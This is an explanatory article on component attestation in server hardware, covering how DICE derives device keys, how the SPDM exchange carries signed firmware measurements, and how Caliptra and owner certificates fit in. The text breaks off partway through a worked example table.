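# Component attestation in server platforms with SPDM, DICE and Caliptra

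## What a server contains and what attestation proves

Component attestation lets a chip inside a computer prove who made it and which firmware it loaded at start-up. Firmware is software stored in a device's own permanent memory that controls the hardware directly. The chip signs a report of its identity and firmware, and another party checks that report against values the manufacturer has published. Three open standards cover different parts of this process. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) defines how a chip derives its keys. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines the messages that carry the requests and signed responses. Caliptra is an open design for the block of circuitry, inside a larger chip, that holds the keys and signs the reports.

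### Inside one AI server

The NVIDIA DGX B300 is a current server for training and running AI models. It draws 14.5 kilowatts and holds eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic). NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, for the release of August 2026, has 21 entries for firmware in the machine. Together with the hardware description that NVIDIA publishes, it gives roughly this inventory:

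| Part | Number | Work |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 8 | Arithmetic for AI models |
| Main processor (Intel Xeon) | 2 | Runs the operating system |
| NVSwitch | 2 | Connects the GPUs to one another |
| ConnectX-8 network card | 8 | Connects the GPUs to other servers |
| BlueField-3 network card | 2 | Storage and management traffic |
| Broadcom PCIe switch | 2 | Routes data between processors and attached devices |
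| Solid-state drive | 10 | Eight for cache, two for the operating system |
| Power supply | 12 | Only in the version that runs on alternating current |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | 1 | Manages the server remotely, even when the main processor is off |
| Programmable logic (CPLDs and an FPGA) | at least 5 | Ties the other parts together |
| Security chips (a TPM and external roots of trust) | at least 4 | Hold keys and check or record firmware |

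That is more than fifty parts, from at least five manufacturers. Many server boards also carry retimers, small chips that restore high-speed signals weakened along the board, and these run firmware too. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), put the number of microcontrollers with programmable firmware in a single system at "tens or hundreds".

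The effects of a firmware attack depend on which component is compromised. According to Regenscheid, a compromised network card can copy data out of the machine, intercept traffic between two parties, or act as a base for attacks on other components. A compromised GPU or drive can also act as such a base, and a compromised drive exposes the data on it. Corrupted programmable logic can prevent the server from starting. The BMC is an especially attractive target because its job is to control the machine without the operating system's involvement. In all these cases the malicious code is in the component, so wiping the drives and reinstalling the operating system does not remove it.

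An attacker can achieve much the same by replacing a part, without breaking its firmware. DMTF is the industry association that writes SPDM, and its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2022) names both counterfeit components and compromised firmware as ways into a server. There are many opportunities to replace parts, because cloud companies assemble servers on demand from parts made by suppliers around the world. The Open Compute Project is a group of data-centre operators and hardware makers. Its *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) concludes that purchase agreements alone cannot assure cloud companies that the parts are secure. The group wanted an automatic way to check, for example, whether a network card still has the firmware its manufacturer installed.

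### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value, 48 bytes in one common case. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated output, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Comparing the hashes of two firmware images is therefore as good as comparing the images themselves, which can be many megabytes long. In attestation, a measurement is usually a hash of firmware or configuration, but it can also be a recorded value such as a version number.

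A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The owner signs data with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches exactly that data. The signature doesn't show who owns the keys, so an issuer creates a certificate by signing a public key and a name together.

Certificates form chains. In the arrangement DMTF describes, a manufacturer has a root certificate, whose private key it may keep offline. The root key signs an intermediate certificate for, say, one product family, and the intermediate key signs the certificate of an individual device. The party checking the device verifies each certificate's signature with the public key from the certificate above it, and also checks the validity dates and permitted uses. The chain must end at a root that the checking party already trusts.

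Certificates are public, so anyone can copy a valid chain. The device must also show that it has the private key that matches the lowest certificate in the chain. It does this by signing a challenge that includes a fresh random number, which prevents an attacker from replaying a recorded answer.

### Secure boot and measured boot

When a chip powers on, no earlier code can check the first code that runs. This code is part of the root of trust, the hardware and fixed code whose correctness everything else depends on. Regenscheid defines a root of trust partly by the fact that nothing in the system can detect its misbehavior. Manufacturers therefore usually make this code impossible to change or require every change to be verified before the device accepts it.

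From there, a device can treat the next piece of code in two ways. One is secure boot, in which the device runs a firmware image only if its signature verifies against the manufacturer's public key. The device stores either the key or, to save space, a hash of it. If it stores only the hash, the firmware image includes the full key, and the device checks that key against the stored hash before using it.

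Measured boot records the code that each stage loads but does not block any of it. Before starting the next stage, each stage hashes it and stores the result. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives an example in which read-only code measures a bootloader and the bootloader measures the operating system kernel. The bootloader must not be able to alter its own measurement. Otherwise, a malicious bootloader could replace its hash with the expected one and leave no trace.

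Neither method replaces the other. Secure boot accepts any image with a valid signature. That includes malicious firmware signed with a stolen key and, unless the device also checks version numbers, old releases with known security holes. Measured boot would expose both, because their hashes differ from the current image's, but only if someone reads the record and acts on it. The Open Compute Project therefore requires an attesting device to do both.

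### Who checks the report

Birkholz and colleagues name the parties involved in attestation. The attester is the device that produces the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence against reference values, the measurements a manufacturer publishes as correct for a given release. The relying party bases a decision on the verifier's result. In one example, a company releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that has passed verification.

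In a server, the attester might be a network card, the verifier might be the BMC, and the relying party might be the software that decides whether the machine may run customers' workloads. In the Open Compute Project's procedure, the verifier identifies which devices are present, collects their measurements, and checks each certificate chain and signature. It then accepts each device or chooses a remedy, such as repairing, isolating or disabling it.

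In this procedure each device reports only on itself. A switch may pass messages to a drive behind it, but the switch's report does not cover the drive. The verifier receives dozens of separate reports, none of which is a signed inventory of the server. Birkholz and colleagues describe a different arrangement for what they call a composite device, in which a lead attester gathers the other reports and adds evidence about the layout of the whole machine. The lead attester then needs a trustworthy way to determine what is connected to it.

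### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The phrase "passing attestation" covers at least four different claims about a device, and the evidence for them varies a good deal. Engineers and policymakers use the phrase as though it stated a single fact.

One claim is that the chip is genuine. The verifier has a certificate chain that ends at the manufacturer's root and a fresh signature made with the private key for the chain's leaf certificate. This proves only that something with access to the key made the signature. Concluding that the chip is genuine also requires assuming that the key never left the chip and that the manufacturer certified only its own products' keys. These assumptions are not trivial; the Open Compute Project advises designers to protect keys as if attackers already controlled the factory's networks.

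Another claim is that the chip booted a particular firmware, and the evidence for it is a signed measurement that matches a reference value. This evidence depends on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and code that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. DMTF acknowledges that the software handling SPDM messages belongs to this base, and that a compromise of the base is undetectable. A match also does not show that the firmware is free of flaws, because if the official release has a flaw, the reference value describes that flawed release.

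A boot measurement describes firmware at the moment it is loaded, so it can't prove that the chip is still running that firmware. If an attacker exploits a bug an hour later and changes the code in memory, the stored hash stays the same and the device keeps signing it. The random number in the challenge ensures that the signature is fresh, but the measurement being signed still dates from boot.

The last claim is that the chip that signed is the chip doing the work. A signature identifies a key, but not the slot holding the device that owns the key or the processor handling a customer's data. An impostor device could forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine device elsewhere and return the genuine answer, and the certificate, signature and measurement would all be correct. This is a relay attack, one form of substitution attack, in which one part is passed off as another or a genuine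 part answers for a different one.

### Where the standards came from

The older approach to attestation in personal computers and servers uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which in its discrete form is a separate security chip on the main board. A TPM stores keys and measurements and signs reports, but as Birkholz and colleagues point out, it collects no measurements itself. Another component has to supply them, so the report is only as reliable as that component. Mihalcea, an engineer at the chip designer Arm, describes the TPM as too expensive for small microcontrollers and susceptible to some physical attacks, and traces DICE to a Microsoft design for devices that could not support a TPM.

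The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that also maintains the TPM standard, announced DICE in September 2017. It presented DICE as a technology for the "Internet of Things", meaning small connected devices, and hardly mentioned servers. DICE also works for servers because it needs so little hardware. It splits the boot into layers and gives each layer a secret that depends on the code loaded, so a device with altered firmware ends up with different keys.

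In the same period NIST was widening its own guidance, which had previously dealt with the main processor's boot firmware. Special Publication 800-193, which Regenscheid drafted in 2017, extended the guidance to the other devices in the machine. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) announced the final version that May. SP 800-193 sets three duties: protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect such changes, and recover from them. NIST had destructive attacks in mind as well as spying, since damaged firmware can permanently disable a system. Attestation mainly helps with detection. It cannot prevent changes, and restoring the device requires another mechanism.

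SPDM gave parts from different manufacturers a common protocol. It is now an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706:2026, which DMTF lists as covering version 1.3.1 of the main specification. Version 1.4, from May 2025, is the first with algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, according to PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*.

Caliptra came last, launched by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA in October 2022 (Shah, 2022, *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra*). Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, said the industry had been heading towards "a number of bifurcated solutions". Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* describes a reusable block for processors, GPUs, drives and network cards. The block was put inside the chip for security as well as commercial reasons. CHIPS Alliance's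 *Caliptra*, the current specification, argues that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can get round a separate security chip with an interposer, a small device fitted on the wiring to the memory that stores the firmware. Reaching a block within the main chip is much harder. The change is far from complete, as the DGX B300's firmware list of August 2026 still includes a TPM and several external roots of trust.

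In a chip that uses all three standards, the Caliptra block derives the chip's keys by the DICE method at startup and stores measurements of the firmware that the chip loads. When the BMC later sends an SPDM request, software elsewhere on the chip handles the message and passes the data to Caliptra for signing. The signed answer then goes back to the BMC for checking. Manufacturers can also adopt the standards separately. SPDM works with keys that a factory loads into the device, and the Open Compute Project treats DICE as optional.

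### Kinds of evidence

Much of the public information about these standards consists of design documents written by the organisations that promote them. A specification defines what a conforming device must do, and a careful one also lists the attacks its designers chose not to address, but it does not show whether a chip on sale conforms. Mathematical proofs provide stronger evidence on a narrower point. A proof can rule out every attack of a defined kind on a model of the protocol, but it does not cover programming mistakes in a real device.

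Code audits are the natural way to look for such mistakes, but each audit covers only one version of the code, and finding no mistakes is weak evidence that there are none. Experiments on hardware can establish that an attack works and roughly what it costs, though usually for only one or two products. Learning how many devices in use give valid answers requires querying deployed servers, and the result holds only for the machines the researcher could reach. Cases of stolen signing keys and counterfeit parts prove that these failures happen outside the laboratory, but they are a poor guide to how often, because undetected substitutions are never reported.

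## The design of device identity in DICE

A chip that uses DICE stores one random secret. Each time it starts, it computes its keys from that secret and the hashes of the firmware it loads, so the same chip with the same firmware always produces the same keys.

### From one secret to a chain of secrets

Device identity in DICE starts with the unique device secret (UDS), a random value fixed in one chip. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) requires these values to be statistically unique and unrelated to one another. The length of the UDS limits the strength of every key computed from it. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a detailed specification for implementers, sets a minimum of 256 bits.

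Only the DICE engine can read the UDS. The engine is the first code to run after a reset, often from memory that nobody can rewrite, and it works in four steps:

1. It hashes the next piece of code, layer 0, and optionally any settings that affect how that code runs.
2. It combines the UDS and the hash in a one-way function. The output is the compound device identifier (CDI), which is a secret despite its name.
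3. It locks the UDS until the next reset and erases any trace of it from memory.
4. It starts layer 0 and passes it the CDI.

Each later layer does the same for its successor, using its own CDI in place of the UDS. With F for the one-way function, H for the hash function and Lₙ for the code and settings of layer n, the scheme is:

CDI₀ = F(UDS, H(L₀))

CDIₙ₊₁ = F(CDIₙ, H(Lₙ₊₁))

Manufacturers can choose F. The simplest option is to join the two inputs and hash the result. The Trusted Computing Group prefers HMAC, a type of hash that takes a secret key as a separate input, because a plain hash gives only about half as many bits of security.

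Layer n must destroy or lock its own CDI before it starts layer n+1. Google also forbids layer n from offering later layers any service that uses that CDI.

If an attacker replaces layer 1 with malicious code, layer 0 hashes the replacement before running it, so the malicious code receives a different CDI₁. The attacker may well know the hash of the genuine layer 1, since manufacturers publish reference values, but calculating the old CDI₁ also requires CDI₀, which layer 0 has already erased. Recovering CDI₀ from the new CDI₁ would require inverting F. The remaining option is to write malicious code with the same hash as the original, which a sound hash function makes impractical.

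This argument holds when an attacker replaces code, but not when an attacker exploits genuine code. If a bug in layer 1 lets an attacker read CDI₁ while the layer is using it, the attacker can impersonate the chip from another machine. F is public, so the attacker can also calculate CDI₂ for any layer 2 and pretend to run whatever firmware the verifier expects.

The remedy is to update layer 1. The corrected code has a new hash, so the chip derives a new CDI₁, which the attacker cannot calculate without CDI₀. Mattoon (2017) presented this kind of recovery as a benefit of the design. However, the update does not revoke the old keys, so verifiers must also stop accepting the faulty release.

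In addition to code, the measurement in Google's profile covers configuration data, a hash of the keys that secure boot accepts, and a one-byte mode such as normal, debug or recovery. Switching a chip into debug mode therefore changes its attestation keys even if the firmware stays the same.

### Device identity keys and alias keys

The CDI has to stay secret, so a verifier cannot check it directly. Each layer instead uses its CDI as the seed for a signing key pair. The device identity key comes from CDI₀, and the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026) calls it DeviceID. The manufacturer certifies this key in the factory, and it stays the same as long as layer 0 does. Keys that depend on later firmware are called alias keys.

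In Microsoft's open-source DICE code, the device identity key signs a certificate for the alias key, and that certificate includes the attestation information. Because the chip issues this certificate itself, the manufacturer doesn't have to certify a new key for every chip each time it releases firmware.

As an example, imagine a network card with three layers. Layer 0 is a small piece of boot code that never changes, layer 1 is a bootloader, and layer 2 is the main firmware. The manufacturer releases a new layer 2, and the owner installs it and restarts the card:

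| Item | Where it comes from | After the update to layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UDS | The factory | Same |
| CDI₀ and device identity key | UDS and hash of layer 0 | Same |
| Certificate for the device identity key | Signature by the manufacturer | Same |
| CDI₁ and layer 1 alias key | CDI₀ and hash of layer 1 | Same |
| Certificate for the layer 1 alias key | Signature by the device identity key | Same |
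| CDI₂ and layer 2 alias key | CDI₁ and hash of layer 2 | New |
| Certificate for the layer 2 alias key | Signature by the layer 1 alias key | New |

The card creates the new key and certificate without contacting the manufacturer. The last certificate in the chain contains the new hash, which the verifier compares with the reference value for the new release. The layer 2 alias key signs the verifier's challenge.

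The verifier also has to check the earlier layers' measurements, because a malicious layer 1 could sign a false hash for layer 2. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) makes trust in any layer conditional on trust in every layer before it.

Updating layer 1 changes the keys of layers 1 and 2, even if layer 2's code is identical. Updating layer 0 changes the device identity key itself, so the manufacturer's certificate no longer matches and someone has to issue a new one. A manufacturer can avoid this by putting layer 0 in unchangeable memory. Google instead derives the certified key directly from the UDS. The fixed code uses that key to sign a certificate for layer 0's key, then destroys the private half of the certified key before layer 0 starts.

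Many of these chips have no reliable clock. The Trusted Computing Group's certificate profiles allow them to set the expiry date of the certificates they issue to the end of the year 9999, which means the certificates never expire. A key stolen from an old release therefore still has a certificate that looks valid. To deal with this, the group's attestation architecture allows an entry in a revocation list to name a measurement. Verifiers then reject every certificate that contains that measurement, whichever chip issued the certificate.

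Keys that change with every update are a poor choice for encrypting stored data, because the device would lose access to its own files. Google's profile therefore includes an optional second CDI derived without the code and configuration. It relies on secure boot to block malicious code, which could otherwise receive the same secret.

FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, requires keys to come from an approved random generator. To accommodate this, the Trusted Computing Group allows a chip to generate a key once, store it and use the CDI to control access to it. Altered firmware has the wrong CDI, so it cannot retrieve the key.

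### The list of measurements in the certificate

The chip reports its measurements in a certificate extension called DiceTcbInfo, or TCB info. It has these fields, apart from two that hold version numbers:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| vendor | The organisation that created the measurement |
| model | The product name that goes with the measurement |
| layer | The DICE layer that the measurement describes |
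| index | A number that distinguishes several instances of the same type |
| type | A machine-readable description of the measurement |
| fwids | One or more hashes of firmware or settings, each with the name of its hash algorithm |
| flags | Yes-or-no statements about the state of the measured firmware |
| flagsMask | The flags that the device is actually reporting |
| vendorInfo | Further details in the vendor's own format |
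| integrityRegisters | A list of named hashes, absent from the 2024 version |

A verifier can look up the reference values by any combination of fields, such as the hash alone or the vendor, model, type and version together.

Nine of the flags describe the firmware's state, and all nine are warnings. They cover firmware that:

- lacks its normal configuration
- is insecure
- is recovering from a failure
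- allows debugging
- is vulnerable to replay
- is vulnerable to unauthorised updates
- goes unmeasured after loading
- is changeable
- lies outside the trusted computing base

The notRuntimeMeasured flag marks firmware that is not measured after loading. It signals that the running code may differ from the code measured at boot, but it does not detect or prevent such a difference.

When a mask is present, a debug flag of zero means that debugging is off only if the matching mask bit is one. If the mask bit is zero, the flag has no meaning, and a verifier that ignored the mask could conclude that debugging was off when the device had reported nothing about it. If there is no mask, every flag counts.

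Every field is optional, and so is the extension if the device supplies the information another way. Two products that support DICE may therefore report different information.

The Trusted Computing Group strictly requires any value that affects the CDI behind a key to appear in the certificate for that key, unless the value can never change on the device. Without this rule, a key could change with no visible cause. Google's profile does not fully fit this rule, because it allows a "hidden" input that affects the keys but appears in no certificate. One intended use is to give a device new keys when it changes owner.

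The main technical addition to the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* between version 1.1 (2024) and the July 2026 draft of version 1.3 is the integrityRegisters field. Each register has a name or number and can hold hashes from several algorithms. Together the registers can record a series of boot events or updates made while the device is running. Version 1.1 had a long chapter on the roles of attester, verifier and relying party, which the new draft leaves to a separate framework document. The draft also makes the rule about CDI inputs in TCB info a binding requirement, marked by a capitalised "MUST". The draft is still open for public comment, and the group advises against designing products from it.

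### Certificates from the owner

A data-centre operator can issue its own certificate for a key inside a device it has bought. Verifiers then follow the chain to the operator's root instead of the manufacturer's. One advantage is that a fleet with parts from many manufacturers needs only one root.

The other advantage is security. The operator relies on the manufacturer's certificates only when it enrols the device. If someone later steals the manufacturer's signing key and certifies fakes, verifiers that trust only the operator's root will reject the fakes and can still accept the devices already enrolled. The Open Compute Project, which is drafting a specification for the procedure, calls this trust in the manufacturer "point-in-time".

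Enrolment begins with a certificate signing request, a message that contains the public key to be certified. In SPDM 1.3, only the new key signs this request, so the operator cannot tell whether it came from the device or from an impostor using its own key. The draft adds an outer signature from an attestation key that already has a certificate. The signed envelope also contains a random number from the operator and a list of the inputs that determine the new key.

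The operator checks the envelope, issues the certificate and stores it in one of the device's certificate slots. In CHIPS Alliance's documented procedure, the operator can then read the certificate back, validate the chain and use that slot for later attestations.

The operator's protection depends on which key it certifies. If the key comes from the UDS alone, anyone who extracted the UDS before delivery can still calculate it. Caliptra has a second identity key that also depends on random values in fuses, which the owner can set when the chip arrives, so someone who has only the UDS cannot calculate it.

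A key can also depend on firmware, in which case its certificate works only while that firmware is installed. The Open Compute Project gives the example of a machine's tenant who certifies a key that depends on the owner's configuration and the first changeable firmware. The certificate stops working if the owner changes either one, but works again if the owner restores the earlier state, so revoking it permanently requires a revocation list.

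Even with owner certificates, the operator still depends on the manufacturer. A fake that passes the first check will receive a genuine certificate from the operator, and the manufacturer still supplies the fixed code, the firmware and usually the reference values. The draft specification was incomplete in January 2026 and did not yet explain how an operator finds out which keys a device has.

### The DICE Protection Environment

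In the basic scheme, each layer of firmware handles its own CDI, and one bug can expose it. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Protection Environment* (2024), a review draft, describes an isolated service that keeps the CDIs and private keys. Firmware receives only a handle, a temporary reference that works for a single command. That command can return a new handle for the next one.

In the draft's example with two pieces of firmware, read-only code passes the UDS and the hash of the first firmware to the service, then gives the resulting handle to that firmware. The first firmware submits its handle with the hash of the second, and bars the second from deriving further identities. The second firmware uses its own handle to obtain a certificate chain and a signature on the verifier's challenge. Neither piece of firmware has a CDI in its memory.

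The service can also support a tree of identities, in which one component starts several others and derives an identity for each. This suits a large chip with many processors. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification secures sensitive information while enhancing device performance* (2025), Caliptra uses the specification to derive identities for other parts of the chip around it. The service can tie each handle to a "locality", such as one processor, so that code running elsewhere on the chip cannot use the handle.

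In the draft's example, the calling firmware supplies the hash of the next component. The service does not inspect the component, so the new identity is only as accurate as the caller's measurement.

The launch statement's claim that firmware "no longer needs to be trusted to carry out sensitive DICE operations" is true of storing keys and calculating with them. However, the Trusted Computing Group acknowledges in its draft that the service cannot fully make up for vulnerable firmware. An attacker who controls firmware with a live handle can still request signatures, but can no longer simply copy the key and use it on another machine.

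The strength of the isolation also varies, because the specification allows anything from a separate security processor to an ordinary operating system kernel. The presence of a DICE Protection Environment is therefore little evidence of how well a chip protects its keys. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Protection Environment Command Response Buffer* (2025) specifies a hardware interface to the service, and Trusted Firmware-M's *DICE Protection Environment* documentation describes that open-source project's implementation as a work in progress.

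### What the design assumes

DICE depends on the UDS being secret. Anyone who knows it can calculate every later secret for any firmware, because all the other inputs can be public. The Trusted Computing Group requires the chip to block access to the UDS whenever debugging is on, but accepts that the manufacturer may know the value.

How likely that is depends on how the UDS gets into the chip. Google describes three methods:

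- **Generation outside the chip.** A secure facility creates the UDS and its certificate, and the factory loads both. The facility is supposed to delete its copy, which a buyer cannot check.
- **Generation inside the chip.** The chip combines its own random data with random data from the factory, and outputs only a public key for the factory to certify.
- **Certification on demand.** The chip creates its UDS in the same way, but the manufacturer keeps only a hash of the public key. An online issuer certifies the key later if the manufacturer confirms that the hash is in its records.

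Google's profile also guards against chips that never received a UDS. Such a chip uses a string of zeros instead, so anyone could calculate its keys. For the two methods that put a certificate on the chip, the profile requires the factory to test that a UDS of zeros does not reproduce the chip's CDI.

DICE also depends on its engine, the first code to run, being correct. A manufacturer that puts the engine in unchangeable memory cannot fix bugs in chips it has already sold. The Trusted Computing Group therefore also allows engines that the manufacturer can update, but an update does not normally change the CDI. A verifier would then see the same keys and measurements as before, even if the new engine leaked the UDS. Mathematically verified DICE code reduces the risk of mistakes, but a verifier cannot tell from a certificate which engine a chip contains.

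Finally, the factory has to be honest, because a certificate chain cannot prove that the certified key is inside a real chip. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that part of the trust has to come from design reviews, audits of the manufacturing process and physical security, which are outside the protocol. Most buyers cannot carry out these checks themselves, and thieves have stolen secrets from chip suppliers.

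## The design of the SPDM exchange

In SPDM, a requester, often the server's BMC, sends requests to a responder, the device under examination, which replies. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines the messages separately from the link that carries them, so the same exchange can run over a slow management bus or over PCIe, the fast connection between a server's processors and its cards.

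### One attestation, message by message

Suppose a BMC checks a network card. A full check takes seven pairs of messages:

| Request | Response | Content of the response |
|---|---|---|
| GET_VERSION | VERSION | The SPDM versions that the card supports |
| GET_CAPABILITIES | CAPABILITIES | The card's optional functions, such as signed measurements |
| NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | ALGORITHMS | The card's choice from the BMC's list of hash and signature algorithms |
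| GET_DIGESTS | DIGESTS | A hash of each certificate chain on the card |
| GET_CERTIFICATE | CERTIFICATE | One certificate chain, in pieces if necessary |
| CHALLENGE | CHALLENGE_AUTH | A signature made with the private key for the chain's leaf certificate |
| GET_MEASUREMENTS | MEASUREMENTS | Firmware hashes and other records, with a signature if the BMC asks for one |

Every SPDM device has to support the first three request-response pairs, which establish the protocol version, capabilities and algorithms for the rest of the exchange. If the BMC and the card have no version in common, the exchange ends.

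The digests save time because a BMC that already has a copy of the certificate chain can compare the hashes and skip the download if they match. Otherwise it requests the chain by position and length. In DMTF's example, the chain is 2,560 bytes and the device can send only 2,048 bytes at a time, so the requester has to send two requests.

The challenge then tests whether the card has the private key. The request contains a 32-byte nonce, which is a random number used once, and specifies which certificate chain the card should use. The requester can also ask for a single hash that summarises all the card's measurements, or only those in the trusted computing base. The card's response contains the hash of its certificate chain, a nonce of its own, the summary if requested, and the signature.

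The BMC's nonce prevents the replay of a recorded response, but not a relay attack. DMTF recommends but does not require that the nonce be random, and a requester that repeats its nonces loses the protection against replay.

### The bytes under the signature

Both sides keep a transcript of the messages in order. For the challenge, the transcript M has three parts:

M = A ‖ B ‖ C

The symbol ‖ means joining the bytes end to end. A is the version, capability and algorithm messages, six in all. B is any digest and certificate messages the two sides exchanged, and is empty if the BMC relied on its stored copy. C is the CHALLENGE request and the CHALLENGE_AUTH response up to the signature.

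The card hashes M and puts a 100-byte prefix P in front of the result. The input to the signature algorithm is:

P ‖ H(M)

In version 1.4, P consists of the text "dmtf-spdm-v1.4.*" four times (64 bytes), four zero bytes, and the text "responder-challenge_auth signing" (32 bytes). With SHA-384, H(M) is 48 bytes, so the whole input is 148 bytes. The prefix ties the signature to one protocol version, role and purpose, so an attacker cannot present a signature on measurements as the answer to a challenge.

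Including part A in the transcript exposes tampering with the negotiation. Suppose an attacker on the bus deletes the strong algorithms from the BMC's list, so that the card chooses a weak one. The card's transcript then contains the shortened list while the BMC's contains the original, so the hashes differ and signature verification fails. This defence assumes that the attacker cannot forge signatures under the weaker algorithm.

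Signed measurements have their own transcript, made up of A followed by the measurement requests and responses. This transcript leaves out the certificate messages, so DMTF recommends completing a challenge first so that a signature covers them too.

Signing is slow, so the BMC can request measurements one at a time and ask for a signature only on the last response. That signature covers the whole series unless the BMC sends another kind of request in between, which clears the transcript and leaves the earlier responses unsigned. The BMC should not act on any measurement until it has verified the signature.

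### Measurement blocks

The card reports each measurement in a block that starts with a one-byte index, a one-byte format code and a two-byte length. In DMTF's own format, the next three bytes give the type and size of the value, and the value follows. A block with a SHA-384 hash is 55 bytes long.

| Type | Value reported |
|---|---|
| 0 | Code in unchangeable memory |
| 1 | Changeable firmware |
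| 2 | Hardware configuration, such as fixed settings on the board |
| 3 | Firmware configuration |
| 4 | Manifest in the manufacturer's own format |
| 5 | Debug state and operating mode |
| 6 | Firmware version number |
| 7 | Security version number (SVN) |
| 8 | Running hash of a series of events |
| 9 | Information with no security role, such as boot progress |
| 10 | Manifest in a format that a named organisation defines |

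One bit in the type field shows whether the value is a hash or the raw data. Raw data suits version numbers because the verifier may want to accept any version above a minimum.

To compute a running hash, the device starts with a value of all zeros. For each event, it appends the new data to the current value and hashes the result. The final value depends on every event and on their order. A verifier can check it against a log by repeating the calculation.

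DMTF fixes the meaning of only two indices, 253 for a manifest and 254 for the device's mode. Manufacturers assign indices 1 to 239, so index 3 might be the main firmware on one card and a configuration setting on another. To interpret these indices, the verifier needs the manufacturer's documentation or a manifest from the device that describes its other blocks.

The mode block shows whether the device is in normal operation, manufacturing, validation, recovery, return for repair or decommissioning. It also covers debugging, including whether anyone has used invasive debugging since the device left manufacturing. Invasive debugging can expose or alter security-critical firmware. Like the DICE flags, each entry has a separate bit that shows whether the device reports that state.

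Some devices cannot take new measurements on request. Such a device reports this in its capabilities message, and a requester that wants fresh values has to reset the device first.

### Certificate slots

A device has up to eight certificate slots, numbered 0 to 7. Slot 0 contains the default chain, and the company that assembles the server or the eventual owner can fill the others. The lowest certificate in slot 0 is either a certificate for a fixed device key or an alias certificate of the kind DICE produces.

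On a device without support for multiple keys, all the slots share one key pair for each signature algorithm. An owner's certificate in slot 1 then certifies the same key as the manufacturer's certificate in slot 0, so a thief who extracts the private key can impersonate the device under either certificate.

Since version 1.3, a device can have different keys in different slots and restrict each key to certain uses, such as challenges or measurements. A verifier that challenges one key and accepts measurements signed by another must establish that both keys belong to the same device. Slots 1 to 7 may also contain generic certificates, and DMTF does not require these to identify a device.

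A manufacturer can avoid certificates by loading the device's public key into the verifier in a secure setting, such as the factory. This may suit a fixed pair of parts, but replacing either one means loading a key again.

### Encrypted sessions

Anyone on the bus can read the exchange so far. SPDM can also set up an encrypted session, and it can do so in two ways.

With certificates, the requester sends KEY_EXCHANGE, which contains a temporary public key. The device returns its own temporary public key and signs the transcript with its certified key. Each side combines its temporary private key with the other's public key to compute the same secret. The signature stops an attacker in the middle from substituting a different temporary key. The final messages, FINISH and FINISH_RSP, confirm that both sides have the same secret and transcript. The two sides then derive separate encryption keys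 for each direction.

The alternative is PSK_EXCHANGE, which uses a pre-shared key, a secret that both sides already have. It needs no certificates or signatures, which suits small devices, but the evidence is weaker because the requester has the same secret as the device. Anyone who steals the requester's copy can impersonate the device, and the requester cannot use the exchange to convince a third party, since it could have produced the messages itself. Researchers trying to prove the protocol secure also found an authentication flaw in this mode.

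Two PCIe standards build on SPDM sessions. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the traffic on a PCIe link in hardware and detects tampering. The host sends the device its link keys inside an SPDM session. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs device assignment, which gives a virtual machine direct use of a device or part of one. It is meant for confidential virtual machines, whose memory the server's operator cannot read. The device first locks its configuration, and the virtual machine then examines the SPDM evidence and a report on the device's interface. The device can access the virtual machine's private memory only after the virtual machine accepts both. The two standards help show that the chip that signed the evidence is the chip that receives the data, because the link keys come from a session with the attested device. They still depend on that device's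 firmware to keep the keys secret.

### Checks after the exchange

SPDM carries evidence but does not decide whether to accept a device. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), the international edition of the standard, expressly leaves policy decisions to others. A careful verifier has five things to do:

1. **Validate the certificate chain.** The verifier checks the chain up to a root it trusts. An optional field gives the manufacturer, product and serial number, which the verifier can compare with purchase records.
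2. **Check for revocation.** SPDM has no message for this, so the verifier must get the issuer's revocation list some other way. Expiry is no help, because DMTF also recommends a date in 9999 for the leaf certificate in slot 0. A BMC on an isolated network may have an old list and not know that a certificate is on the new one.
3. **Verify the signatures.** The verifier uses its own transcript, including the nonce it sent.
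4. **Compare the measurements with reference values.** This step detects altered or unexpected firmware.
5. **Apply the owner's rules.** For example, the owner may reject devices in debug mode or with an SVN below a certain number.

The reference values must come from the manufacturer by a separate route. A manifest from the device can help the verifier interpret the measurements, but compromised firmware could supply a false manifest along with false measurements.

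One format for reference values is the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force. A CoRIM file is compact, and the manufacturer can sign it. Each entry pairs a description of a component, such as its vendor and model, with the measurements the verifier should expect. NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) is part of a guide to device attestation and to sharing reference measurements in this format. The verifier must also trust the key that signs the manifest, since someone who controls that key can make malicious firmware look correct.

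For example, an owner might have two genuine network cards of the same model and require a security version number (SVN) of at least 5. Card A has the current firmware, and Card B has an older release with a known security flaw.

| Check | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Ends at the manufacturer's root | Ends at the manufacturer's root |
| Revocation | Not on the list | Not on the list |
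| Signatures | Valid | Valid |
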